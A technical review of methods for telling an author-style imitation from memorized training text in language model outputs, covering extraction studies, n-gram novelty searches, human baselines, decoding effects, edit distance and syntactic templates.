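# Telling style imitation from memorized text in language model outputs

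## Style imitation and memorized text: what each is and why they look alike

When asked to write in the manner of a particular author, a large language model can produce either style imitation or memorized text. Style imitation is new text that has the author's habits of wording and syntax without repeating the author's passages. Memorized text is text from the training data that the model reproduces word for word or nearly so. Machine learning researchers, forensic linguists and copyright lawyers all have reasons to tell the two apart, but they often can't do so from the output alone.

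An invented case shows the problem. Suppose that the novels of one Hester Vane were part of a model's training data. Vane's narrators like to describe a small household action and then add an "as if" clause that gives some object or animal a human errand. One of her novels contains the sentence "The ferry was late, and my father counted the gulls twice, as if one of them might owe him money." Somebody now gives the model the words "The ferry was late, and", asks it to go on in Vane's style, and runs the request three times:

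- *my aunt folded her gloves and unfolded them, as if the crease might tell her the hour.*
- *my father counted the gulls twice, as if one of them might owe him money.*
- *my father counted the gulls again, as if one of them might owe him rent.*

The gloves sentence does not appear in Vane's work, but the gulls sentence does. The rent sentence is hers with two words changed, so a search for the exact wording would miss it. A reader who likes Vane but has not read that novel would probably accept all three as hers.

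Real models behave in both ways. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, report giving the openings of novels to Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta released for anyone to download. From a snippet of the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it produced the entire book with a 99.2% match to the original; most of the differences were formatting and American spelling. Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* was also in the training data, but from its first few sentences the same procedure produced new first-person narration that did not follow the book. The new text did name the hero, James Stark, whom the prompt had not mentioned, so the model had retained some information from the novel or from what other people had written about it.

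### How a model arrives at a sentence

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words; 50 tokens are about 37 English words. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine the probability of each possible next token, given the text so far. In an example from Lemley and Cooper, "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" after "The dog barked at the". A separate rule then picks one token, either by drawing at random according to the probabilities or by always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding). The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

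The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. For a prompt $p$ and a continuation $y$ of $\ell$ tokens:

$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A continuation's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so small drops in those probabilities make a long continuation much less likely. If every token has a probability of 0.99, random sampling produces a given 50-token continuation about 60% of the time. At 0.9 per token, this falls to about once in 200 attempts, and at 0.5, to about once in $10^{15}$. A model that reliably reproduces a long passage under random sampling must therefore assign a probability close to 1 to nearly every token in it.

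Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the training texts, token by token. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) points out that the best solution to this task would be to memorize what follows every opening in the data. Models with very large training sets mostly do not do this. GPT-2, the model in that study, had a prediction error only about 10% smaller on its training text than on text it had not seen. Most of what it learned must therefore have helped it predict unseen text too, including spelling, grammar, the structure of news reports and, presumably, the way certain authors write.

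In terms of probability, a style is spread out and a memorized passage is a spike. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of the kinds of information that language models retain, describe style with a formula from earlier work. It treats the model's probability for a text $y$ as a weighted mixture of the authors in the training data:

$$p(y) = \sum_{\phi} w_\phi \, p_\phi(y)$$

Each $p_\phi$ is one author's way of writing, and $w_\phi$ is how prevalent that way of writing is in the model's output. A request for "the style of Hester Vane" raises the weight on her component, and the gloves sentence is one of many possible draws that would have fit equally well. This is an idealization, and nobody can read such components off a real model. Lemley and Cooper compare memorization to a loaded die that comes up three 95% of the time. After "my father counted the", nearly all the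 probability goes to "gulls" and hardly any to "coins" or "boats". They add that the peak can cover a cluster of near-copies that differ in a comma or a small change of syntax. Such a cluster could produce the rent sentence.

Researchers commonly compare an output with existing text by counting n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. The gulls continuation has 15 words and therefore 13 three-word runs, or trigrams, all of which are in Vane's novel. Nine of those 13 are also in the rent continuation. Longer runs are much more sensitive to the change. Of the rent continuation's eight runs of eight words, only "as if one of them might owe him" is in the novel.

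### Memorization, reproduction and extraction

*Memorization* means that a model's weights hold information about a specific training text, so that the model gives that text unusually high probability. *Reproduction* means that an output matches an existing text word for word or nearly so, whatever the cause. *Extraction* means that someone has prompted a model to reproduce a training text and shown that the reproduction comes from memorization.

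Researchers use these terms differently. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) uses "extraction" only when a user tries to get the training text, and "regurgitation" for any output that copies it, whether or not the user wanted it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) distinguishes *extractable* memorization, which an attacker can bring out without having the training data, from *discoverable* memorization, which appears when a researcher prompts the model with part of the training text. Hartmann and colleagues use "memorization" more broadly. They say a model can memorize a writing style, and they treat successful imitation as evidence that it has. By that definition, even the gloves sentence comes from memorization, and the contrast with imitation disappears. Most extraction research keeps the contrast by using the word only for particular texts.

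Under these definitions, the three are not interchangeable. A model may never output text it has memorized. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) counts a book passage as memorized if Llama 3.1 70B gave it a higher probability than it gave to comparable passages it could not have seen. For one book, that threshold was about $10^{-21}$. Someone would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a passage just above the threshold at least once. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. A company can also filter the model's output so that text stored in the weights never reaches users. Failure to extract a passage is therefore weak evidence that the model did not memorize it.

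The converse inference, from a reproduced passage to a memorized one, is the more tempting mistake.

### Where a match can come from

An output can match an existing text because of the model's weights, because of the prompt, or because the wording is predictable. Predictable wording also comes from the weights, but it reflects general knowledge of English that the model would have without that particular text. A match is evidence of memorization only if it depends on the model having been trained on that text.

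The clearest case of copying from the prompt is an instruction to repeat. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, imagines a user who types "Repeat after me" followed by the first sentence of *Harry Potter*. A good chatbot returns the sentence. Although the match is exact and the sentence was very likely in the training data, the output is not evidence of memorization, because the chatbot only had to follow the instruction.

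The original definition, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, counts a string as extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that every string then qualifies, because a prompt can ask the model to repeat it. Excluding plain repetition doesn't help much, since a user can ask for the sentence in lower case instead. The researchers avoided this problem by using only short prompts.

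Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues later ran the repetition test at scale on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model whose training data is public. They took the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries in the training data and 3,000 from after the data was collected, and told the model to repeat each passage exactly. It reproduced 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the unseen ones, a difference well within sampling error. A researcher who tested only the training passages could have wrongly reported a 70% extraction rate, but the similar rate on unseen passages shows that this result isn't evidence of memorization. A test that uses unseen passages to set its threshold therefore needs no special rule against repetition prompts.

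Prompts can also leak text in less obvious ways. In another of Cooper's invented examples, a researcher prompts a model with a plot summary in which a hobbit named Frodo and his companion Sam decide late one night to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and the same eight words appear in the book. The summary supplied the names, the marsh and the order of events, so a competent writer could have written those words without having read the book, even though the names make the match look too specific for chance.

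A model can complete predictable phrases without extra hints in the prompt. One that has seen fairy tales, for example, will put "time" after "once upon a". *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) describes longer cases, in which a model learns a template, such as a rising series of numbers, and fills it in. The model can then reproduce a sequence perfectly even if that sequence was never in its training data. Repetition can also make text look memorized. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* reports that picking out the GPT-2 samples with the highest probability produced many false alarms, most of which repeated the same phrase over and over.

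Short stretches of ordinary prose are also predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues gave the base version of OLMo 2 32B 50 tokens from a Wikipedia entry and checked whether its next 10 tokens matched the original exactly. They matched for 7.54% of passages from the training data and 1.84% of passages from later entries, which the model could not have memorized. The second rate is about a quarter of the first, so about a quarter of the matches on training passages may reflect predictable text rather than memorization.

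Extraction researchers usually guard against coincidental matches by requiring a minimum length, by convention at least 50 tokens. Cooper explains that every added word multiplies the ways a sentence could have continued, so the chance of a coincidental match falls steeply with length. The rule is sensible for ordinary prose, but it doesn't protect against prompt copying, since the passages in the repetition test were 50 tokens long, and it does little against predictable text such as a count from 1 to 100.

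### Why the usual measures rise for both

Even if the prompt contained none of Vane's sentences and the language is not especially predictable, the three continuations about the ferry are hard to sort with the two most obvious measurements.

One is a score for how much a text resembles an author's writing. Such scores often come from a neural network that turns each text into a vector, called an authorship embedding, so that texts by one author lie close together. In *PersonalBench* (2026), the average similarity was 0.756 for texts by the same blogger and 0.626 for texts by different bloggers. A good imitation of Vane should raise the score, but so should a page copied from her novel, probably by more, since she wrote it. The same confusion arose when *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) compared six models as mimics of product reviewers.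 The model with the best score had copied whole sentences from the sample reviews in its prompt.

The other measurement, the count of shared phrases, has the opposite problem. An author's style consists partly of favourite phrases, so a model that imitates Vane well will write "as if the" about as often as she does and will share more short n-grams with her novels than a poor imitation would. People also repeat their own wording. Gupta and Ishihara compared separate reviews by the same reviewers and found 58 exact sentence matches.

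A skilled mimic and a copyist can both produce a high style score and many short overlaps. Long overlaps separate them better, but a couple of substitutions can break up a long overlap, as in the rent sentence. The gloves sentence counts as new only relative to the books someone has searched, and outside researchers do not know what many models were trained on.

The remaining empirical question is whether word counts, style scores and extraction tests, alone or together, can separate new text in an author's style from stored text, and how often they err. Hartmann and colleagues say that repeating a stored fact takes no generalization, mimicking a style takes some and writing a new story takes a lot, but they acknowledge that no clear line divides memorization from generalization. If the methods do find a boundary, the theoretical question is what researchers can infer from it about how models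 generalize. When researchers report extracting some percentage of a book, how much of that figure comes from the weights, how much from the prompt, and how much from the ordinary predictability of English?

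## Counting word sequences shared with the training data

When a model's training data is public, researchers can search it for every run of words in an output and count how many they find. This is the most direct comparison available and requires no theory of style, but the search must be fast. A reader could check the three ferry sentences against one novel by hand. However, the Pile, a public corpus used to train several open models, has 334 billion tokens, and a single 1,000-token output contains about half a million runs of various lengths.

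### Indexing a corpus

One solution is a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. Occurrences of the same phrase are next to each other, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary, so a program can find and count them in a few dozen steps. The public search tool infini-gram works this way. A lookup takes about 30 milliseconds, according to *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026).

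*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) uses a different method, adapted from genome research. Its program, Rusty-DAWG, turns the corpus into an automaton, a graph in which every run of tokens in the corpus is a path. The program reads an output one token at a time and follows the matching path. If the next token is not on the path, it drops tokens from the start of the current match until the match can continue. Search time depends on the length of the output, not the size of the corpus, but the graph takes about 29 bytes per corpus token, compared with 7 for a suffix array.

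At each token, the program records the length of the longest match that ends there. The paper's example uses single characters as tokens. The corpus is "hello\$world\$", where the dollar signs mark the ends of documents, and the output is "lloyd":

| Character of the output | l | l | o | y | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest match ending there | l | ll | llo | none | d |
| Its length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

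The mean length is 1.4 and the maximum is 3. The same row of numbers gives the *n-gram novelty* of the output, which is the share of its n-grams that do not occur in the corpus. Of the five single characters, only "y" is new, so novelty is 1/5 for n = 1. Two of the four pairs are new ("oy" and "yd"), two of the three triples ("loy" and "oyd"), and both runs of four. In general, an n-gram is new exactly when the longest match ending at its last token is shorter than *n*. If $L_i$ is the longest match ending at token $i$ and the output has $N$ tokens, then

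$$\text{novelty}(n) = \frac{\#\{\, i \ge n : L_i < n \,\}}{N - n + 1}$$

The definition of n-novelty in the paper gives the share of runs of length *n* that occur in the corpus. This is evidently a mistake, since the paper's example and graphs use the share that do not. The curve of novelty against *n* never falls, because if a run occurs in the corpus, so does every shorter run within it. A text copied whole from the corpus would have a flat line at zero.

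*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* points out that an exact search undercounts because it misses copies whose token sequence has changed, whether through editing, paraphrasing, a curly quotation mark or a moved line break. Indexes also have gaps. For example, the public one for OLMo 2 leaves out the separate mix of data on which those models finished their pretraining. Even a count of zero may only mean that the server was down, so the researchers began every batch of searches with "It is a truth universally acknowledged", which they knew to be in the corpus, and saved no results if that search found nothing.

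### How much overlap is normal

An overlap count means little without a comparison to new human writing, because people also repeat earlier text often, mostly without knowing it. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) made an early comparison in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, using a set of tests they named RAVEN.

The study tested three small models trained on Wikitext-103, a set of Wikipedia articles with 103 million words, and GPT-2, trained on 7.7 billion words of web pages. Each model continued 1,000 passages from a test set it had not trained on. The human baseline was the actual continuation of each passage.

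Short word sequences in the models' output appeared in the training data more often than those in human text did. For the Wikitext models, 2% to 3% of two-word sequences were new, compared with 6% in the human text, and 17% to 22% of three-word sequences, compared with 31%. Above six words, the models' output was slightly more novel than the human text. Most of the models' five-word sequences were also new, so the models were not mainly stitching together long pieces of their training data. GPT-2 even coined words such as "IKEA-ness".

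However, several of GPT-2's outputs, each more than 1,000 words long, appeared in full in its training data. McCoy and colleagues suspected that repetition in the data caused this copying. For example, Wikitext-103 has 159 articles about different years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition, and they share many sentences. A 100-word passage from these articles occurs 56 times in the training set, and all three models trained on Wikitext-103 reproduced it.

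Merrill and colleagues repeated the comparison at a much larger scale, using Pythia, a family of eight open models trained on the Pile. They had each model write 500 documents of 1,000 tokens from an empty prompt. Like McCoy and colleagues, they first took their human baseline from held-out text, the Pile's validation set, but it was useless as a baseline because too much of it also appeared in the training data. A quarter of the validation documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data, 13.6% shared a run of 100, and 2.4% matched the training data for their whole length.

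A short calculation shows why this cannot be chance. Suppose that no token ever has a probability above $q$, given the text before it. A particular n-gram then has a probability of at most $q^n$ of appearing at a given place. A corpus of $|C|$ tokens contains at most $|C|$ different n-grams, so

$$P(\text{a new n-gram is not in the corpus}) \ge 1 - |C|\,q^n$$

The second term shrinks exponentially as *n* grows, so it soon offsets the size of even a 334-billion-token corpus. Merrill and colleagues assumed that nine tokens in ten carry at least 1.8 bits of uncertainty, which corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.29. Under that assumption, nearly all runs of 23 tokens or more should be new. They concede that the assumption may be too strong, but the validation set fell so far short of this prediction that duplicated documents are the only plausible explanation.

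The replacement comparison text was Reddit posts and scientific papers from after the Pile's collection date. The largest Pythia model's output was slightly more novel than this text at short lengths and less novel at long ones. In the model's output, 8% of two-token runs did not appear in the Pile, against 5% in the human text. For ten-token runs the figures were 93% and 98%, and for 100-token runs they were 99% and 100%. Many of the long matches were software licences and boilerplate code. One 64-token run from the Apache licence occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile.

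These results contradict RAVEN for both short and long runs of words. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the size of the models and the training data. For short runs, the way the models chose their words seems at least as likely an explanation. McCoy and colleagues used *top-k sampling* with *k* set to 40, which lets a model choose only among its 40 most probable next words and so removes many unusual word pairs. Merrill and colleagues set no such limit in their main Pythia experiments, and when they did impose one, Pythia's text also became less novel than the human text at short lengths. For long runs, the difference may come from the human baseline. If the RAVEN test sets shared passages with the training data, as the Pile's validation set did, the human text would have looked less original than it was, and the models would have looked more original by comparison.

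### The effects of model size and decoding

The table gives longest-match lengths, in tokens, from Merrill and colleagues. They show how much the result depends on the baseline, the size of the model and the rule for picking tokens. *Temperature* is a sampling setting that favors likely tokens more strongly when it is below 1 and less strongly when it is above 1.

| Text | Mean longest match | Longest match anywhere |
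|---|---|---|
| Human, Pile validation set | 29.94 | 1,000 |
| Human, after the Pile's collection date | 4.74 | 66 |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 4.18 | 187 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 5.07 | 270 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 6.19 | 376 |
| Pythia, 12 billion, temperature 0.5 | 14.22 | 983 |
| Pythia, 12 billion, temperature 1.1 | 4.34 | 375 |

Larger Pythia models overlapped more with their training data at every sequence length, perhaps because they have more capacity to memorize it. Matches in text from the three smallest models were shorter on average than those in human-written text. McCoy and colleagues had found no clear effect of model size, but the largest model they tested was GPT-2.

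Decoding settings affected the share of new sequences more than model size did. At a temperature of 0.5, only 71% of the ten-token runs from the largest model were new, compared with 93% under ordinary sampling. One probable reason is that training makes runs from the training data more likely. For runs of more than ten tokens, the model's loss (its prediction error) on the last token was roughly half as large when the run occurred in the Pile. Ordinary sampling still often departs from such a run, but a lower temperature makes the alternatives less likely, so the model more often continues the run as it appears in the training data.

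The most extreme result came from beam search, a method that keeps several candidate texts and searches for the most probable text overall. With eight candidates, almost none of the sequences in the output were new, even those 100 tokens long. But beam search from an empty prompt always gives the same output, so this result rests on one generated text, which happened to contain 408 consecutive tokens from the training data. When the researchers used pieces of training documents as prompts instead, the effect was much weaker.

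The 12-billion-parameter model had the same weights, and so the same memorized text, in all these runs. Yet its mean match fell from three times the human figure at a temperature of 0.5 to slightly below it at 1.1. A novelty curve therefore describes the text a model produces under particular settings and is a poor gauge of how much the model has memorized. The mean can also hide rare copying, since the output at 1.1 still contained a match of 375 tokens.

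### Overlap in ordinary use

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, measured overlap when people ask chatbots for ordinary things, such as a travel blog post, a film review or a tutorial on changing a tyre. They call such overlap *non-adversarial reproduction* because the user is not trying to extract training data. They wrote or collected 3,696 prompts for 15 tasks and gave them to versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini.

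The training data of these models is secret, so the researchers searched ten terabytes of web text from before March 2022. They counted a string as reproduced if at least 50 characters of it appeared there exactly. This threshold is much shorter than the 50 tokens, or 150 to 200 characters, that extraction studies usually require. They also subtracted whatever the model could have copied from the prompt.

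By this measure, between about 7% (Gemini) and 15% (Claude 3 Opus) of the average output consisted of text that already existed online. Overlap depended heavily on the task, averaging more than 27% for encyclopedia entries, while half of the short stories had none. Only about 2.5% of outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. One of the longest matches was a 1,170-character passage from a Wikipedia article on black holes, and most of the others contained code.

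For comparison, Aerni and colleagues collected human stories, film reviews and explanations from after the models' training cutoffs. The median human text had no overlap in any of the three genres. Models overlapped more than humans on average in stories and explanations, but in film reviews the human average was above 7% because of plagiarism. Of 135 reviews that overlapped almost entirely with existing text, the researchers traced 101 to older reviews on the same site and 21 to other websites. A human baseline can thus contain copies even when every text in it is recent.

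The overlap rate counts all 50-character matches equally, whether the text is rare or a common phrase. Claude 3 Opus wrote "they had to be very careful not to let the German", which is on only a handful of web pages, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which anybody might write. Aerni and colleagues say the line between common phrases and problematic copying is fuzzy and subjective.

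In their one attempt to isolate memorization, they asked the models to write news articles about real events from before and after the models' training cutoffs. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, and they conclude that memorization has a significant influence. It probably does, but the web text they searched also covered many of the earlier events and none of the later ones, so the names, official titles and stock descriptions that belong to an earlier event had more chances to match. Human reporters writing original articles about both sets of events might show part of the same gap.

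When the researchers added an instruction not to reproduce existing text, the average overlap rate of the Llama 3.1 models fell from around 16% to around 6%, but some outputs still contained strings of 600 to 700 characters from the web.

### Open models and their complete training data

Searching the real training data has become much easier since the work on Pythia. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a public tool that highlights the parts of an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in its training data. It takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) rebuilt the method to process large batches and traced 200,000 outputs from three open models. The largest was OLMo 3 32B, whose pretraining data has about six trillion tokens.

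To test how much the prompt matters, the researchers generated outputs from an empty prompt, a single common word, an everyday sentence, a sentence that resembled the training data but was not in it, or the first 50 tokens of a training document, as in extraction tests. The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data, with ranges across models and corpora.

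| Prompt | Outputs with a match of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| Unseen sentence close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| None | 1.9–41.4% |

The 41.4% figure, which is for OLMo 3, is less alarming than it sounds. When Barmina and colleagues inspected 100 of the model's matching outputs, 72 were coding exercises or other code. Without a prompt, a model tends to produce the kind of document that is duplicated many times in its training data. But duplication was not the whole explanation, because for two of the models the same pattern held for passages that occur only once in the data.

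Of the outputs prompted with text from a training document, only 1.0% to 2.2% continued with the next 50 tokens of that document. Most of the long matches came from other documents in the corpus, so a test that compares each output only with the source of its prompt would miss them.

Searching only part of a model's training data can understate how much the model copies. DFM Decoder, one of the models, began as an English model, and its developers then trained it further on a mixture that was two-thirds Danish. Without a prompt, it mostly writes Danish. Barmina and colleagues found a match of 50 tokens in 11% of these outputs when they searched the Danish corpus, but in 1.9% when they searched the English corpus.

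The study also indicates how long a match can be when no model has copied anything. Its everyday and in-domain prompts were human-written sentences, and the researchers had removed any that appeared whole in the training data. The longest match in each sentence still averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens, and one reached 49. This is just below the 50-token threshold, though Barmina and colleagues say they did not calibrate the threshold on unseen text.

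### Novelty as a measure of creativity

Several researchers have used the same counts to study whether models write creatively. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) suggest in *AI as Humanity's Salieri* that much of the apparent creativity of language models comes from human writing on the web, which the models recombine. Their *Creativity Index* measures how much of a text one could rebuild from pieces of existing text.

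The *L-uniqueness* of a text is the share of its words that lie outside every matching run of *L* or more words. Unlike n-gram novelty, it counts words rather than runs. In the "lloyd" example, two of the three triples are new, but the matching one covers three of the five characters, so the uniqueness for *L* = 3 is 2/5. The index is the sum of these shares over a range of values of *L*, and a higher index means less overlap.

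Lu and colleagues used RedPajama, a collection of 900 million web documents, as their reference corpus. In their main comparison, which counted only exact matches, the human texts scored 52.2% higher than the models' texts for novels, 31.1% higher for poems and 115.3% higher for speeches. When they also counted close paraphrases, it took about 13 documents on average to cover half of a model's text and about 41 to cover half of a human text. The number of sources is more informative than the amount of overlap, because a copied passage should have one main source while ordinary phrases have many. But they caution that a match does not prove that the model memorized a specific document, because the same fragment may occur in many texts, including some outside their corpus.

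These rankings depend on what the reference corpus contains. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) also searched a version of RedPajama but found the opposite order, with longer matches for human text than for model text in all five genres they tested, from news to fiction. Their human texts came from public datasets similar to the sources in the index, and some may well have been in it. Lu and colleagues had removed every document that contained a copy or quotation of the human text under test, which prevented the text from matching copies of itself.

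A second disagreement concerns the training that turns a *base model* into an assistant. Lu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, lowered the Creativity Index by 30.1% on average. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, found the reverse when they compared the base and assistant versions of OLMo 7B. The share of new five-word runs rose from 41.3% to 70.5% in single lines of poetry, and from 52.0% to 55.9% in answers to practical puzzles. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest the results differ because they searched the model's own training data, while Lu and colleagues searched the web at large.

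That explanation seems weaker because Anand and colleagues also searched general web text but found less overlap for assistant models than for base models. The three studies also used different models, prompts and kinds of text, and Padmakumar and colleagues had only one pair of models. It is still unclear whether assistant training makes a model copy less or only moves its output into a hedged, tidily structured style that was uncommon on the web when the reference texts were collected.

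Novelty is not the same as good writing, since a model that produces random words will score very well on novelty. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the connection between novelty and good writing by asking 26 professional writers to read short passages closely. Half the passages came from fiction in the *New Yorker*. In the main study, OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 32B wrote the other half from summaries of the same stories. The writers made 8,618 judgments of individual phrases. A phrase counted as creative if a writer found that it made sense by itself, fitted its context and was original.

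The researchers used the training data of the OLMo models to score each phrase's novelty, estimating how surprising the phrase was given the longest part of it that occurs in that data. More novel phrases were more likely to be judged creative, with the odds roughly doubling for each standard deviation of novelty. About 91% of the judgments on the most novel quarter of phrases were still "not creative", but this is weaker evidence against the score than it seems, because creative phrases are rare at any level of novelty. Readers judged only about 7% of all the phrases creative. Stronger evidence of the score's limits is that a quarter of the creative phrases were less novel than average. One of them was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", in which every piece is common and the effect depends on the story around it.

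The more novel a phrase from either OLMo model was, the less likely it was to fit its context, but the researchers found no such relation in the human-written *New Yorker* passages. Padmakumar and colleagues saw something similar when they raised the temperature of OLMo 7B. The share of new n-grams kept rising, but beyond a certain point the quality of the text fell faster. A low overlap score may therefore come from original writing or from incoherent model output.

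### From a body of text to a single phrase

With a suitable human baseline, a novelty curve can show whether a model repeats its training data more than people do, and at what lengths. It can also show how repetition changes with the model, prompt or temperature. For the longest sequences, it can identify particular matches that a person can look up and read. Apart from these matches, the results are useful but describe only averages.

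The match rates for Pythia don't show whether a particular phrase was memorized. About 7% of the ten-token sequences from the largest model were in the Pile, compared with 2% for new human text. If the human figure is a fair estimate of how often ordinary writing matches the corpus, about two in every seven of the model's matches need no special explanation, but the count doesn't show which ones. Even the other five may be stock phrases that cautious sampling favours, rather than text remembered from any one source.

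Shorter runs provide almost no evidence. About 92% of Pythia's two-token runs were in the Pile, but so were 95% of those in the human text. Finding a pair of words in the training data therefore doesn't show how a model came to write it.

Hester Vane's sentence falls between these extremes. The phrase "as if one of them might owe him" is eight words long, about as much as an unseen everyday sentence may share with a large corpus. If an index finds it only in her novel, that is a good reason to suspect that the novel is the source, and a better one than a match found in ten thousand places. But the phrase's rarity in the corpus does not show how likely the model was to write it without having been trained on the novel.

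Average writers are also the wrong baseline when the task is imitation, because a good imitator shares more of Vane's short phrases than they do. Better baselines would be people who imitate her without copying, or a book of hers that the model has never seen. Most of the studies above did not ask a model to write like a particular author, but Saakyan and colleagues computed the Creativity Index for imitations of famous authors, some by trained writers and some by language models. They found that experts tended to prefer the version with the higher index, but they did not test whether any imitations contained text from the famous authors' books.

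## Reproduction that exact matching misses

Changing two words hid most of the rent sentence from an exact search. If a model changed every fifth word of a page by Hester Vane, no run longer than four words would survive, and a count of n-gram novelty would score the page much like ordinary prose. Researchers have built looser measures, which compare texts by near-copied passages, grammar, plot or style. Looser measures catch more disguised copying, but they also more often flag writers who copied nothing.

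### Near-verbatim text

The standard measure of a small change is *edit distance*, also called Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, counted in characters, words or tokens. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ units of text $a$ and the first $j$ units of text $b$. Then

$$D(i,j) = \min\{\,D(i-1,j)+1,\;\; D(i,j-1)+1,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+[a_i \ne b_j]\,\}$$

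The bracket is 1 if the two units differ and 0 if they are the same. The distance between an empty text and another text is the number of units in the other text. A program fills in a grid of these distances, and the last cell gives the distance between the two full texts.

In words, the rent continuation is at distance 2 from Vane's sentence, because "again" replaces "twice" and "rent" replaces "money". In characters, the distance is 9, because turning "twice" into "again" takes five edits and turning "money" into "rent" takes four (*m* becomes *r*, *o* becomes *e*, *e* becomes *t*, and *y* is deleted). The gloves continuation is 14 word edits from Vane's sentence and has only 17 words, so the measure easily separates the altered copy from the new sentence.

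However, edit distance handles reordering badly. Suppose the model had written "as if one of them might owe him money, my father counted the gulls twice". Every word is Vane's, but the distance is 12, almost as large as for the gloves sentence. An exact search would catch this copy because nine consecutive words are unchanged.

A text is *near-verbatim* if its distance from the original is at most a stated tolerance. In an example from *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a model gave the exact continuation of a training passage a probability of 0.1431, one altered copy 0.1477, and another 0.0671. The chance of getting some near-verbatim copy, including the exact one, was therefore at least 0.3579, two and a half times the chance of an exact copy. The figure is a minimum because there are too many near-copies to add up.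 With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has about 2.5 million variants that differ by one substitution and about three trillion that differ by two.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, made an early estimate of how much exact matching misses. They repeated a standard extraction experiment and scored the results both by exact match and by whether the BLEU score exceeded 0.75. BLEU, a measure from machine translation research, reflects how many of the output's runs of one to four words also occur in the reference text. The models had memorized up to twice as many passages by the BLEU standard as by exact matching.

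The researchers also tried to prevent copying in GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile. Whenever the next token would have completed a ten-token run that was common in the training data, their program made the model choose a different token. This made the outputs less similar to the training passages, but some were still close copies with slight changes in spelling, punctuation or wording. Blocking exact matches doesn't remove the memorized text from the model, and anyone who searched only for exact matches would wrongly conclude that the copying had stopped.

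The factor of two is less certain. Ippolito and colleagues chose the 0.75 threshold by reading examples, and they warn that it may overcount or undercount copies. They are not sure that a human reader would consider every match a copy. Many of the close copies that remained despite the blocking were lists of numbers, which may simply be predictable. A looser rule also lets more texts match by coincidence, so it needs its own check on unseen passages.

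### Sentence templates

Another approach discards the words and compares only the grammar. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) replaces each word with one of 36 part-of-speech tags, such as "adjective" or "singular noun". The phrases "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" both become determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun. A *syntactic template* is a run of tags that recurs often in a collection of texts. The paper takes the 100 most common runs in each collection and mainly reports results for runs of six tags.

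The gulls and rent sentences have identical tags, since "twice" and "again" are both adverbs and "money" and "rent" are both nouns. Comparing tags would therefore catch the altered copy. But "my father counted the gulls twice" has the same tags as "her lawyer burned the letters again", which is not a copy.

When Shaib and colleagues had models summarize film reviews, an average of about 95% of the summaries contained at least one template, compared with 38% of human texts (the average of 46% for reference summaries and 29% for the original reviews). Comparing these percentages exaggerates the gap, because a longer text has more chances to contain a template. Per word, OLMo 7B and GPT-4o used templates at almost the same rate as the human summaries (0.041 against 0.040), although Llama 3 70B used nearly four times as many. All the models used more templates per word than people did in news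 summaries, but most used fewer in summaries of medical evidence. Some models therefore do overuse templates in some genres, but frequent template use is not a general sign of machine text.

To find out where the templates came from, the researchers tagged ten billion tokens of OLMo's pretraining data and listed the 50,000 most common six-tag runs. In the detailed results, the list included 75% of OLMo's templates, 73% of templates from human writing, and 35% of randomly chosen runs that were not templates. The paper's abstract instead gives 35% as the figure for human-authored text and contrasts it with a figure close to 75% for the model. When the researchers added OLMo's fine-tuning data, the list included 76% of OLMo's templates and 78% of the human ones.

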